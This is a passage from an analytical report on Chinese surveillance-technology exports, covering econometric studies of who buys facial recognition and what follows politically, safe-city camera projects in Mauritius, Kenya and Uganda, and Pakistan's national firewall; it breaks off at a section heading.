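The estimate was 0.474, or 47.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.030. The standard error measures how much an estimate is likely to vary by chance. The 95 per cent interval, which extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, contains the values that fit the data reasonably well. Here it runs from about 0.42 to 0.53, so chance is not a plausible explanation. β₁ was close to zero, so China was an ordinary exporter of the other technologies for its size and location. Its advantage in facial recognition barely changed when the economists dropped all American exports (0.494, standard error 0.025),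 so American secrecy did not create it.

The "frontier technology" comparison group only roughly matches its name. The economists matched ten technologies to 16 broad customs codes, one of which covers steam turbines. They also had to compare customs records, which capture nearly all trade, with announcements, which do not, so their main results use only whether two countries traded, not how much.

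Beraja and his colleagues trace the advantage partly to China's own police. In earlier work, which Kao summarizes on his website, the same four economists found that unrest in a Chinese locality led its government to buy more facial recognition, and that the companies with these contracts then became more likely to export. The contracts gave them income and data, such as street video to train their software. China's domestic surveillance thus helped create the product that its companies sell abroad, even if no official intended to export a form of government.

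### Which governments buy from China

The economists next looked at Chinese exports alone to see who buys them, replacing the variable "the exporter is China" with "the importer is an autocracy or weak democracy". They classified governments by their Polity score, a standard rating of political institutions from −10 to 10, and counted those below 7 as autocracies or weak democracies. The interaction term then measures whether China's AI exports skew towards such governments more than its other advanced exports do.

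China's exports do lean towards autocracies and weak democracies, by an estimated 0.222, with a standard error of 0.103. The paper describes this as a 22 per cent increase, but the unit is percentage points. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 2 to 42 points, so the tilt is probably real but its size is very uncertain. For American exports the estimate was −0.015, with a standard error of 0.077, so there was no detectable tilt. In an earlier version of the paper, Beraja and colleagues (2023) gave the simple shares: 44 per cent of China's deals went to autocracies and weak democracies, against 24 per cent of America's.

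American companies' bans on some sales to governments or police do not explain the difference. Three of the 23 American companies in the data adopted such bans, starting with Microsoft in 2018 and followed by IBM and Google. But in the deals from before 2018, American exports already leaned clearly towards mature democracies (−0.230, standard error 0.104), and China's leaned the other way, though less certainly (0.166, standard error 0.099).

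A more serious rival explanation is that autocracies and weak democracies tend to be poorer and more populous. The economists ran the same test on 167 other characteristics of importing countries and found that some predicted Chinese AI sales just as well. The estimate was 0.237 for an above-median labour force and 0.290 for above-median energy production. Their main regression controls for total GDP but not for population or income per person. The apparent link between autocracy and Chinese surveillance imports could therefore reflect large, poor countries buying many cheap cameras. Greitens, who studied Chinese police platforms rather than all surveillance AI, had found that a country's level of democracy made little difference.

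Chinese aid did not explain the pattern, though the economists had wondered whether aid-funded infrastructure made Chinese equipment the natural choice. Countries that received more aid were no more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI (0.004, standard error 0.049), and accounting for aid left the political tilt almost unchanged, at 0.218. This result is an average over many countries, and credit can still decide an individual sale, as it did in Ecuador. Nyabiage, in *Chinese surveillance tech rolled out in Africa with ZTE, Hikvision and Huawei*, reports that African governments use Chinese credit lines for such systems.

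### Purchases in years of unrest

If governments buy surveillance AI to control their citizens, they should buy more of it when citizens protest. The economists measured unrest with GDELT, which uses software to extract events from the world's news. They counted more than 18 million events, ranging from protests and assaults to "demands" and "disapproval". They then compared each autocracy or weak democracy with itself in other years, after removing changes that affected all countries at once.

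In a year when unrest was one standard deviation higher, a country's chance of importing Chinese surveillance AI was 7.3 percentage points higher, with a standard error of 4.1 points and a confidence interval that just included zero. Allowing each country its own time trend raised the estimate to 9.4 points, with a standard error of 4.7 points and an interval that just excluded zero. Imports did not rise two years before the unrest, and mature democracies showed no such pattern.

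The economists take this as evidence that unrest causes the purchases. That is plausible, but a third event could cause both. For example, a president who tries to stay in office beyond the legal limit may provoke protests and order cameras in the same year. The purchases also follow the unrest surprisingly quickly for large public contracts. Ecuador took about four years to go from an official visit to its first working centre.

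Imports of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern, but Chinese investment in infrastructure did not rise with unrest. This fits the view that buyers wanted means of control better than the view that China was making a general push into troubled countries.

It is less clear whether they looked specifically to China. The economists say that American exports did not respond to unrest, but their estimate for those exports was 0.110, with a standard error of 0.152, which is too imprecise to distinguish between no response and a large one.

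### Did elections get worse?

The economists next compared elections held in 46 autocracies and weak democracies from 2005 to 2007, before the trade began, with those held at the end of the period. Their index for each election combines answers to questions such as whether the opposition could stand, whether the media favoured the incumbent, whether violence broke out and whether international monitors attended. They asked whether the index fell further in countries that had imported more Chinese surveillance AI during high unrest.

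A one-standard-deviation increase in these imports was associated with a fall of 0.556 on the index (standard error 0.209). That is a large difference, since the index's standard deviation across the hundred countries is only 0.7. The result held after controlling for total AI imports, total unrest, trade and GDP. The results were more mixed for the separate parts of the index and for narrower or different sets of imports.

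| Imports during high unrest | Change measured | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese surveillance AI | Whole index | −0.556 | 0.209 | −0.97 to −0.15 |
| Chinese surveillance AI | Fair elections | 0.091 | 0.340 | −0.58 to 0.76 |
| Chinese surveillance AI | Unbiased media | −0.357 | 0.213 | −0.77 to 0.06 |
| Chinese surveillance AI | Peaceful elections | −0.774 | 0.197 | −1.16 to −0.39 |
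| Chinese surveillance AI | Election monitoring | −0.473 | 0.107 | −0.68 to −0.26 |
| Chinese smart-city systems only | Whole index | −0.206 | 0.240 | −0.68 to 0.26 |
| American surveillance AI | Whole index | −0.671 | 0.360 | −1.38 to 0.03 |

The clearest decline was in the index's measure of peaceful elections. This measure records riots and violence around elections, so it overlaps with the unrest that the economists used to select the imports. The measure of fair elections, which includes whether a government bars or harasses its opponents, showed no decline. There was also no clear decline for smart-city systems, the deals where the customer is most clearly a government.

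The economists found stronger support in a second test. They followed countries from year to year, rather than comparing the start and end of the period, and looked at elections soon after each purchase. Chinese imports that coincided with unrest were again followed by lower scores on the whole index (−0.106, standard error 0.032). This time, the pattern also appeared for fair elections and for smart-city systems. The association is therefore probably not an accident of one method, although the two tests differ on which parts of an election suffered.

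The American figure is the most important one for judging whether China's norms spread through its exports. Importers of American surveillance AI showed a fall of 0.671, with a standard error of 0.360. That estimate is too noisy to establish a decline, but it gives no reason to think Chinese equipment did more damage than American equipment would have. If a government that is already tightening control can buy tools from either country, the decline reflects its own plans more than the politics of the country that sold them.

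Beraja and his colleagues accept much of this. They write that the imports and the electoral decline may be "joint outcomes of regimes' move towards greater political control", rather than one causing the other. Elsewhere they go further, suggesting that China's rise as a technological leader "may enhance and beget more autocracies abroad". Their election results are consistent with this but do not establish it.

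The paper also gives two definitions of high unrest. In the text, it means any year with unrest above the median, which would include about half the observations. In the note to the table of results, it means unrest more than one standard deviation above the mean, which would normally select far fewer. The final years of the comparison also differ, from 2019 to 2021 in the text and from 2018 to 2020 in the note. If the note is right, some of the purchases in the record came after the last elections the economists measured. With only 46 countries, choices like these could change the estimate considerably.

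### One transition against five

The economists also counted how many autocracies and weak democracies became consolidated democracies. One of the 21 countries with above-median imports of Chinese AI during high unrest did (about 5%), compared with five of the 23 with below-median imports (about 22%). The economists suggest that surveillance AI and other tactics of control "may indeed entrench non-democratic regimes", but note that the sample is small.

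Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, measures how easily chance could produce such a gap. If imports had nothing to do with democratization, the six transitions would fall at random among the 44 countries. Exactly one of the six countries would be a heavy importer in 706,629 of the 7,059,052 possible combinations, a probability of 10.0 per cent. The probability that none would be a heavy importer is 1.4 per cent.

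A two-sided test also counts results at least as unlikely in the other direction. The chance that five of the six are heavy importers is 6.6 per cent, and the chance that all six are is 0.8 per cent. The four probabilities add up to 18.8 per cent, for a p-value of about 0.19. Even if the imports had no effect, a gap this large would turn up about once in every five or six such samples. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they rule out chance. One more transition among the heavy importers would have narrowed the comparison to two against five.

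### Huawei equipment and digital repression

A newer study offers better evidence of an effect on what governments do. Carter and Carter (2025), in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, examined 153 Huawei projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017, worth about $1.6 billion. Communications equipment, such as telephone and internet networks, made up 90 per cent of that value, so the study provides little evidence about facial recognition in particular.

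The two political scientists used a generalized synthetic control to estimate how much repression each recipient country would have had without its Huawei project. The method finds patterns over time in countries that received no Huawei project, then works out which mix of those patterns best matches each recipient before its project began. It projects that mix forward and compares the result with what actually happened. They measured repression using country experts' ratings from V-Dem, a research project on democracy.

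Repression rose in autocracies after Huawei projects worth at least $1 million. Internet filtering increased by 0.399 (standard error 0.093), shutdowns by 0.433 (0.102), monitoring of social media by 0.395 (0.165) and arrests for online political content by 0.207 (0.077). The first three effects each equal an estimated fifth to a quarter of the average difference between autocracies and democracies, and the effect on arrests about a tenth. The effects took a year or two to appear.

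Carter and Carter tested several other explanations and found that the general spread of broadband and telephone lines did not raise repression, and neither did Chinese aid or arms, which makes it less likely that the experts assumed the worst of any country close to China. Ratings from Freedom House gave similar results. Still, a government may decide to repress its critics and then order the equipment to do it. The method can account for trends already under way, but not for a change of policy in the year of the contract. The "joint outcomes" problem therefore remains, though it is smaller here than in the election results.

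In democracies, Carter and Carter found no clear or consistent effect. They argue that courts, free media and active civil societies restrain what officials do with the same equipment. One of their examples is Costa Rica, the fourth-largest recipient of Huawei projects, where the president set up a unit that gathered confidential personal data from other public bodies. In 2020 prosecutors raided the presidential offices, the legislature held hearings, and the president closed the unit. Carter and Carter do not say that the unit used Huawei equipment, so the case shows that Costa Rica's institutions are strong, not that Chinese technology was used harmlessly there.

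Autocracies and democracies differ less on surveillance than the paper's summary suggests. For projects of at least $250,000, monitoring of social media rose by 0.275 in autocracies (standard error 0.122) and by 0.205 in democracies (0.110). The two estimates are too close and too imprecise to tell apart. The difference is much clearer for shutdowns and arrests, which the public can see and object to. Democratic institutions may be better at stopping open repression than quiet monitoring.

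Carter and Carter also disagree with Beraja and his colleagues about who buys. In their data, Huawei projects went disproportionately to populous and poorer countries and to those that received Chinese aid, while regime type made no difference once they controlled for such factors. They note that Chinese facial recognition, by contrast, goes disproportionately to non-democracies with a history of unrest, but they do not explain the difference. Part of it may be due to the different controls used in the two studies. The link with aid needs some caution, because Carter and Carter took their Huawei projects from AidData's database of Chinese development finance, which is more likely to record a sale that came with Chinese state money.

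### The case that researchers overstate the export of repression

*Can Big Brother Travel?* (2025), a University of Chicago thesis, argues that China became good at making surveillance technology by watching its own citizens and now sells it to win closer relations with other states, not as part of a coordinated effort to export repression. It describes the buyers as ideologically diverse, with mostly ordinary motives. The thesis finds only limited evidence that Chinese surveillance products reduce unrest, and suggests that protest may increase in the short term.

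The argument about motives is compatible with most of the statistics, because China can sell for commercial or diplomatic reasons even if the buyer uses the product against its opponents. The claim that buyers' motives are relatively benign is harder to reconcile with the rise in imports during unrest.

The protest finding is the least secure part of the thesis. If governments buy surveillance AI because people are already protesting, more protest after a purchase may be the same unrest continuing. Carter and Carter found no sign that Huawei projects led to more protest in autocracies or democracies. In earlier work on China, Beraja and his colleagues found that facial recognition did reduce later unrest, but Chinese police have more data and more officers to act on it than most foreign buyers do.

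These studies measure what governments and protesters did, not whether anyone's idea of proper government changed. Surveys come closer to measuring that. An article in D+C, a development policy magazine, reports on nearly two decades of polling in 940 regions of 18 Latin American countries. Chinese development projects went to 16 per cent of the regions, and support for democracy rose there relative to the other regions. But the projects were general development work rather than surveillance systems, and the polls surveyed the public, not the police officers and ministers who decide how to use a camera network.

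## Chinese-built safe cities in eleven African countries

Chinese companies have sold camera networks to police in at least eleven African countries. The systems are similar, but police have used them differently. Researchers report that police in Uganda used facial recognition to pick out hundreds of opposition supporters for arrest. In Mauritius, opposition leaders have said they fear political use but have not pointed to cases. This difference fits the view that governments buy the systems for their own ends better than the view that Chinese equipment changes how they rule. However, Chinese credit often influenced whose equipment they bought.

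### What the $2 billion covers

The broadest survey of these purchases is *Smart City Surveillance in Africa* (March 2026). It covers systems that recognize faces or number plates in public places in Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. The Institute of Development Studies, a British research institute, published it with the African Digital Rights Network, a group of activists, analysts and academics. According to Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks*, Tony Roberts and Wairagala Wakabi edited the study and the Open Society Foundation funded it.

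The eleven governments had spent at least $2 billion, according to Inter Press Service's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026), which carries the researchers' announcement. Nigeria spent the most, at more than $470 million, followed by Mauritius at $456 million and Kenya at $219 million. The researchers call the total a minimum because governments often keep this spending secret. They found no figures for two countries and only incomplete public accounts for the other nine.

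The Mauritian figure, however, probably includes money not yet spent. It equals the combined price of two 20-year leases listed in AidData's *China Eximbank provides $73.7 million preferential buyer's credit for Safe City Project*: $410 million for cameras and a command centre, and $46 million for police radios. The police pay in instalments, and even if payments began when they signed the leases in December 2017, less than half the sum would have fallen due by March 2026. Mauritius accounts for more than a fifth of the $2 billion, so the total is better read as a mixture of spending and commitments. Mauritius may also rank second only because its figure includes two decades of rent and the Nigerian and Kenyan figures do not.

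Israeli, South Korean and American companies also sell surveillance equipment in Africa, but Nyabiage reports that Chinese companies supplied all eleven countries in the survey. The researchers therefore had no comparison group and could not tell whether police with Israeli or American cameras behave any better. They also found no compelling evidence that the systems had reduced terrorism or serious crime, which could mean that the cameras failed or that nobody had measured their effect properly.

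### From an unsolicited bid to a 20-year lease

Mauritius used Chinese money for police cameras long before it bought a safe city system. In 2005 China's Ministry of Commerce agreed to lend it about 12.4 million yuan, interest-free, for street cameras and police radios, according to AidData's *Chinese Government provides RMB 12.4 million interest-free loan for CCTV Street Surveillance*. A decade later, while an upgrade of the police camera network was under discussion, Huawei sent the government an unsolicited bid. The upgrade grew into a national system with 4,000 cameras. Kasenally reconstructed this history in *The Trappings of the Mauritius Safe City Project* from interviews with members of parliament, journalists and project insiders.

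The government chose Mauritius Telecom, which the state partly owns, without a competitive tender. It used an exemption in Mauritian procurement law that covers national security purchases if the prime minister so decides. The police signed the two leases with Mauritius Telecom in December 2017, the same month as the supply contract with Huawei.

In April 2018 the Export-Import Bank of China (China Eximbank) agreed to lend Mauritius Telecom $73.7 million. The loan was a preferential buyer's credit, a cheap loan that helps a foreign customer pay a Chinese exporter. Its interest rate was 2 per cent, compared with the roughly 7 per cent that Ecuador paid, and it ran for 20 years with no repayments for the first seven. The Mauritian government guaranteed the loan, and its police pay rent to Mauritius Telecom, which the company can use to repay it.

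AidData records that the loan was meant to cover part of the Huawei contract, so Mauritius could not have spent it on a rival supplier. Kasenally suspects that the loan agreement also required Mauritius to use Chinese contractors, which would be normal Chinese practice, but the agreement is secret. The leases run until about 2037, and the last loan repayment is due in March 2038. A government that wanted to replace Huawei's system before then might have to pay for two systems at once, unless the unpublished contracts allow it to end them early.

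The government opened the command centre in August 2019, but the rest of the system was late. By January 2021 contractors had installed smart cameras at 756 of 2,000 planned sites and finished one of seven smaller command centres. Some camera serial numbers did not match the specifications, and some of the communications equipment was no longer being supplied. Wakabi argues in CIVICUS's *African Governments are Using "Smart City" Systems to Monitor Dissent* that such packages leave governments dependent on outside vendors for maintenance and upgrades long after delivery.

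Uganda's experience suggests that this dependence has limits. After the United States sanctioned Huawei in 2019, the interior ministry chose a Ugandan company, Dealan Associates, to maintain the police cameras. Sanyu FM's *Museveni Orders Probe In CCTV Payment Scandal* (2026) describes a letter in which President Yoweri Museveni accused officials of blocking the company's payment while demanding kickbacks. Uganda could change who maintained the cameras, but the system still worked badly. Daily Monitor's *Mega CCTV project called into question* reports that a parliamentary committee had earlier wanted a special audit because the police needed 187 billion shillings just to close gaps in the network. An unnamed source told the newspaper that one police region had a single network technician for more than 600 kilometres of optical fibre.

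Mauritian officials who wanted secrecy did not need to learn it from China, because the leases were contracts between two Mauritian bodies and the exemption from competitive bidding was in Mauritian law. The police refused to show the leases to the country's auditors, citing clauses that forbade disclosure. The auditors replied that such clauses might be unconstitutional, and found that about $25 million of spending had no payment vouchers or supporting documents. Kasenally calls "a culture of opacity and impunity" one of the project's most damaging results. Kasenally also notes that confidentiality clauses recur in big Chinese-funded projects, so secrecy might also have come with the Mauritian loan.

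### Which banks lent the money

Accounts of the eleven-country study differ on the lenders. ADF Magazine, which US Africa Command publishes, reports that the study refers to private Chinese banks. Wakabi, one of the study's editors, describes the lenders as "state-linked". Records of individual loans support Wakabi's description.

China Eximbank is a state-owned policy bank whose purpose is to carry out the government's economic aims. The study's example of a typical deal, reported in Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026), is a $250 million Eximbank loan tied to Hikvision cameras and to a command centre that Huawei or ZTE builds and services. In Ghana, which is not one of the eleven countries, Eximbank provided $200 million for the second phase of a camera network and Barclays Bank of Ghana another $35.5 million, according to Roberts's *Safety and regulating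 risks* (2023).

Cameroon, also outside the survey, borrowed about $42 million from the Bank of China for its cameras. AidData lists an interest rate of 6.3 per cent, more than three times the rate Mauritius paid. The Bank of China is state-owned but lends commercially, which may explain the use of the word "private". A subsidized loan suggests that the Chinese government wanted the sale, whereas a loan at 6.3 per cent could simply be profitable for the bank.

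Uganda borrowed from Standard Chartered, a British bank, to fund its camera project. In September 2018 the government asked Parliament to approve a $104 million loan towards the $126.2 million cost. Parliament of Uganda's *Gov't to borrow US$104 million for cameras* (2018) already names Huawei's Ugandan subsidiary as the contractor. Most of the money for one of Huawei's best-known African contracts therefore came from a non-Chinese lender, which is consistent with the finding that Chinese aid does not predict imports of surveillance AI across countries.

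### Law and use in Mauritius, Kenya and Uganda

Mauritius, Kenya and Uganda bought similar systems from Huawei but have very different institutions. Mauritius has long had a reputation as one of Africa's strongest democracies, Kenya holds competitive elections but has weak checks on its police, and Museveni has ruled Uganda since 1986.

Mauritius had the strongest written protection. Kasenally considers its Data Protection Act one of the best in Africa, but section 44 lets the prime minister lift any of its protections when, in his opinion, national security, defence or public security requires it. The code of practice for the safe city applies this exemption to the camera footage. It is also unclear who holds the footage. The government said the police would have custody, police officers testified in court that Mauritius Telecom held it, and the company replied that the footage was in a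 government data centre.

Mauritian democracy has declined over the past decade or so, and Kasenally points out that the decline accelerated from 2017, when the safe city project began. The ruling party at the time had old ties to the Chinese Communist Party, and in 2021 the prime minister publicly praised the Chinese party as the "architect of modern China". But Mauritius had introduced biometric identity cards in 2013, before Huawei's bid, and many of the later measures, such as expelling opposition members from parliament and suspending a radio station's licence, did not involve cameras.

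Institutions in Mauritius could still stop some plans. In 2021 the telecommunications regulator proposed sending the country's social media traffic through government-controlled servers. Kasenally (2022) reports in *Is Digitalization Endangering Democracy in Mauritius* that the government shelved the idea and that observers gave much of the credit to objections from civil society groups at home and abroad. But parliament passed a cybercrime law and a broadcasting law that year despite public protest.

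Kenya had no general data protection law when its first safe-city cameras, supplied from China, went up in 2014. The law it passed in November 2019 borrows heavily from the European Union's data protection regulation. *Huawei's surveillance tech in Kenya* (Francois, 2020) quotes Adam Lane, a Huawei executive, as saying the police were responsible for operating the system "according to their policies in line with any national laws". By that account, Huawei supplies the equipment and leaves the rules for its use to the customer.

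One reported abuse of the Nairobi system was corrupt rather than political. In 2016 a Kenyan newspaper, The Nairobian, reported that a private auctioneer had worked with a senior traffic officer in the control centre to find people who had defaulted on loans and seize their property. Kenya did pursue its critics in those years, but in ways that did not require street cameras. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2015* (2015) reported that an unprecedented number of bloggers and social media users faced arrest in 2015, mainly for online comments about officials.

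Before the Huawei project, Uganda's police had some cameras, and a 2010 law gave the government broad powers to intercept communications. Uganda passed a general data protection act in 2019, but it did not prevent police from using the system as the opposition had predicted. Roberts writes that police used Huawei's facial recognition to target hundreds of supporters of Bobi Wine, a musician who became President Museveni's main challenger. Wakabi adds that the authorities continued to monitor activists after protests had ended.

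Wakabi also cites Zimbabwe, where he says officials use facial recognition against critics, and Mozambique, where cameras have reportedly gone up in areas of strong opposition support. Both examples are less certain than the Ugandan case. The study's announcement mentions only fears of targeting in Zimbabwe, and the cameras' locations in Mozambique do not prove their purpose, since opposition strongholds are often crowded cities that might get cameras anyway.

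The three governments differ more in their conduct than in their data laws. Uganda and Kenya both adopted general data protection acts in 2019, yet the clearest reports of political targeting come from Uganda, where the president had the most to fear from a popular rival and the fewest institutions to restrain him. With only three countries, this pattern is suggestive at best, but it is consistent with Carter and Carter's finding that Huawei projects preceded more repression in autocracies and had no consistent effect in democracies.

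### Huawei's staff in Uganda and Zambia

The most serious allegation against Huawei in Africa is that its technicians personally helped the Ugandan and Zambian governments spy on opponents. The Wall Street Journal reported this in August 2019, citing senior security officials who said they had worked with the technicians. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Wall Street Journal claims Huawei Technologies staff helped Zambia & Uganda* reproduces part of the report.

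According to the Journal, a team of intelligence officers in Kampala had orders to intercept Bobi Wine's encrypted messages after he returned from Washington in 2018. They spent days trying to get into his WhatsApp and Skype accounts with spyware, failed, and asked for help from Huawei employees who worked in the same offices. The employees allegedly got them into a WhatsApp group, and police arrested Wine and dozens of his supporters. In Zambia, Huawei staff allegedly helped the government access the phones and social media pages of bloggers who ran a news site critical of President Edgar Lungu.

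Huawei and the governments of Uganda and Zambia denied the accusations. Huawei said it had never engaged in hacking, that an internal investigation had found none, and that it had "neither the contracts, nor the capabilities" to do it. Its lawyer wrote to the Journal that the report was false. A spokesman for Museveni asked, "Why spy on Bobi Wine?" and a Zambian government spokeswoman called the article malicious, according to South China Morning Post's *Huawei denies helping governments of Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents*.

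The Journal first identified the spyware as Pegasus, a product of the Israeli company NSO Group. After NSO denied working with Huawei, the newspaper corrected the text to "Pegasus-like spyware" of unknown origin, according to SiliconANGLE's *Huawei employees allegedly helped African governments spy on opponents* (2019). The error weakens the technical part of the story more than its central claim, which rested on officials who had little to gain by admitting that they had needed foreign help. But the officials were anonymous, and no court or public inquiry has tested their account.

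The Journal did not report that Beijing was involved or that Huawei's management knew. If its account is accurate, the Ugandan officers had already chosen their target, had orders to intercept his messages and had tried to do it themselves before Huawei's staff supplied the skill they lacked. The staff would be responsible for helping, but this would not mean that Uganda had learned from China to spy on its opposition.

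### Crime figures in Nairobi

The Chinese government presents its projects in Africa as development and mutual benefit. Its 2006 policy paper on Africa promised "common development" and "shared prosperity", and Chinese state media describe safe cities as a public service. China Daily (2016), a state-owned newspaper, linked the cameras in Nairobi and Mombasa to a 46 per cent fall in crime and to a 14 per cent rise in foreign visitors in early 2016. Tourism depends on so many other things that the rise in visitors shows little about the cameras' effect, but police statistics allow a rough check of the crime figure.

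Huawei said crime fell by 46 per cent from 2014 to 2015 in the areas that the safe city covered, and ITWeb Africa's *ICT collaboration adds layer of safety to Nairobi, Mombasa* attributed the figure to the annual police report. Many later accounts applied the figure to the whole of Nairobi. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, checked the police report and found a smaller decrease in Nairobi and a slight increase in Mombasa. CSIS's *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"* calls some of the company's claims "grossly exaggerated" and describes a Huawei presentation in which an unnamed "XX Safe City" raised citizen satisfaction from 60.2 to 98.3 per cent.

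The police figures do not strictly disprove the 46 per cent fall in crime, because they are for whole counties and the cameras covered only parts of them. But if crime in the covered streets did almost halve, it must have fallen much less, or risen, in the rest of Nairobi. Some offenders may have moved to streets without cameras.

Reported crime fell in Nairobi in 2015, the cameras' first year, while the national total rose from 69,736 to 72,490, according to Daily Nation's *Kilifi leads in murders while Nairobi has most crimes, police report says*. The police credited the cameras. By 2017 Nairobi's advantage had almost disappeared. The city recorded 7,434 crimes that year, 10 per cent more than the 6,732 of 2014. Over the same three years the national total rose by 12 per cent, to the 77,992 reported in the National Police Service's *Annual Crime Report 2018* (2024).

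The result also depends on the starting year. Nairobi's crime fell by 24 per cent between 2013 and 2014, according to Nairobi News' *Nairobi the top crime prone county*, which implies about 8,900 crimes in 2013. The decline thus began before the cameras had been running for a full year. CSIS notes that crime in 2017 was higher than before installation, which is true compared with 2014 but not with 2013. The city recorded 9,717 crimes in 2024 and 9,958 in 2025, according to The Standard's *Nairobi City leads in crime cases* (2026). None of these figures isolates the effect of the cameras, because Nairobi's population has grown and people may report more crimes if they expect the police to come.

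The system may have been more useful in emergencies. Huawei and a police officer who works with the system told Francois that the control centre helped dispatch officers and traced the attackers' vehicle when al-Shabaab militants attacked a Nairobi hotel in January 2019. Neither source is neutral, but a central dispatch room could plausibly save time in an attack even if it has little effect on theft.

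### Police training and the Global Security Initiative

Training can also spread police methods. A Carnegie Endowment dataset lists about 900 Chinese training programmes between 2000 and 2025 for police from at least 138 countries. Such training has become part of China's foreign policy. In 2022 President Xi Jinping announced the Global Security Initiative, a framework for security cooperation with other states, and a 2023 government paper promised 5,000 training places for security professionals from developing countries.

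Those numbers show how many governments China's police can reach, but not whether anyone adopted what the courses taught. An officer trained in Beijing may return to a force with different equipment, or to a superior who has no interest in the lessons. A class on fingerprints is also less likely to carry political assumptions than one on controlling protests. To find out whether a course spread a practice, researchers would need to compare the force's procedures before and after it with those of a similar force that sent nobody. They would also need to know whether the government asked for the course because it already planned to police in that way.

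Chinese companies usually include training and technical support in a safe-city package, according to Wakabi. In Mauritius, Huawei has launched an academy at the national university, and a deputy police commissioner praised the company in one of its promotional videos. However, Kasenally could not establish who had trained the police to operate the cameras. Uganda's shortage of technicians suggests that training there did not meet the system's basic needs. None of this is evidence that trainers passed on Chinese ideas about whom to watch.

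### The argument from African agency

Bulelani Jili, a scholar of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa, argues that African governments also make their own choices about the technology, although many accounts treat them as the objects of a Chinese strategy. His *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa* counts sixteen African governments that use Huawei's surveillance tools, mostly through smart-city projects promoted as a technical answer to development problems. The reasons for adoption include price, availability, gaps in infrastructure and local security threats, according to *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023), a report from DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council.

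Uganda's parliament openly debated such a choice when it considered a loan for cameras. Gunmen had killed several prominent people, including a former member of parliament and a former district police commander, and Museveni had proposed cameras as one remedy. According to the Parliament of Uganda's *Parliament passes loan for CCTV network expansion*, supporters argued that cameras would deter criminals and reduce the number of officers on the streets, while Allan Ssewanyana, an opposition member, objected that 400 of the existing cameras did not work. Parliament approved the loan. The debate was about crime, cost and quality, and would have been much the same with a German or Korean contractor.

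Surveillance and political policing in Africa are also much older than Huawei's products. Earlier rulers relied on informants, secret police and prisons, as Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) points out, and corruption and impunity long predate artificial intelligence. A government's level of freedom does not fully explain whether it buys safe-city systems. CSIS found 73 Huawei safe-city agreements in 52 countries and concluded that a country's income predicted adoption about as well as its freedom rating.

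The DFRLab report acknowledges that the argument has limits, and warns that accounts of African agency that ignore its constraints "only romanticize African volition". A finance minister with little money and one subsidized offer has only a limited choice. Semafor's *China's Digital Silk Road tightens grip on Africa* attributes much of Chinese companies' lead in African digital infrastructure to credit from state policy banks, which rivals find hard to match. Uganda, however, found a British lender and still bought from Huawei.

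A government's choice also may not reflect its citizens' wishes. In Mauritius, some ministers knew little about the safe city, and the public first heard of it in a budget speech the year after Huawei's bid. In Uganda, the opposition Forum for Democratic Change directed its criticism at President Museveni rather than China. Before the 2021 election, it called the cameras "just a tool to track us, hunt us and persecute us", according to Biometric Update's *Uganda invests $126M in CCTV with facial biometrics from Huawei*.

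## Pakistan's national firewall, from a Canadian to a Chinese supplier

Pakistan's national internet filtering system first ran on equipment from the Canadian company Sandvine and moved to Chinese technology in 2023. Because the buyer stayed the same, the switch is an unusually direct test of how much difference a supplier makes. Officials were already blocking websites with Sandvine's equipment. The Chinese replacement lets them see and block more, and its maker can update and manage it from China, but Pakistani officials still choose what to block. Sandvine reformed under American pressure in 2024, after it had left Pakistan.

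### The first version, on Canadian equipment

In 2018 the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority (PTA) invited bids for a Web Monitoring System that would search the web for keywords and block content the PTA considered "immoral". According to Amnesty International's *Shadows of Control* (2025), an investigation into Pakistani censorship and surveillance, the system blocked websites, but its keyword search did not work well.

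It used deep packet inspection, which examines internet traffic as it passes through a network. Such equipment cannot read encrypted messages, but it can usually identify which website or app a person is using, and then slow or block the connection. Network operators also use it for ordinary tasks, such as stopping malicious software and prioritizing urgent traffic.

Sandvine, based in Waterloo, Ontario, supplied the equipment. Francisco Partners, an American private equity firm, had bought the company in 2017, according to Inkstick's *The US Tech Behind Pakistani Digital Surveillance*. Trade records show that Sandvine shipped equipment to Inbox Technologies, SN Skies and A Hamson, three Pakistani companies with a history of government work. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, dates the installation to 2019 rather than 2018, but on either date Pakistan had a central filter several years before it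 bought one from China.

### What the Chinese version added

Sandvine, a Canadian company, pulled out of Pakistan in 2023, and Geedge Networks, a Beijing company, replaced it the same year. Fang Binxing founded Geedge in 2018. He is often called the father of the Great Firewall, the systems that China uses to censor its internet. Amnesty International's *Pakistan*, which summarizes the investigation, describes Geedge's technology as a commercial version of the Great Firewall.

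Geedge's early installation in Pakistan reused Sandvine hardware and devices from the American company Niagara Networks that had been part of the first system. A Hamson, one of the companies that had received Sandvine's shipments, helped install and maintain the new version.

An internal Geedge document from 8 December 2023 places the system at an international gateway in Karachi, two telephone exchanges and the landing station of an undersea cable. The document also records 650,000 web addresses in the system. The New Arab's *Pakistan spying on millions through phone-tapping, firewall, Amnesty says* (2025) gives the same number for links blocked in September 2025, but that figure was almost two years old by then.

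The PTA runs the new system, and its staff can block websites and virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide users' activity by routing their traffic through another computer. They can see who visited which website, and from which phone and SIM card, by drawing on the national identity database. They can also intercept unencrypted email and insert spyware into unencrypted web traffic. According to Amnesty, the system can block two million active connections at a time.

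The PTA issued no public tender for this version. Pakistani media reported that the government diverted 5 billion rupees, about $18 million, from a technology research fund in November 2023. Dawn cites another report of a further 5 billion rupees from the Universal Service Fund, which is meant to bring telephone and internet service to areas without it. None of these reports mentions a Chinese loan like those that financed the cameras in Ecuador and Mauritius. If the reports are right, Pakistan wanted the firewall enough to take money from other programmes to pay for it.

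### How Geedge's product carries Chinese practices

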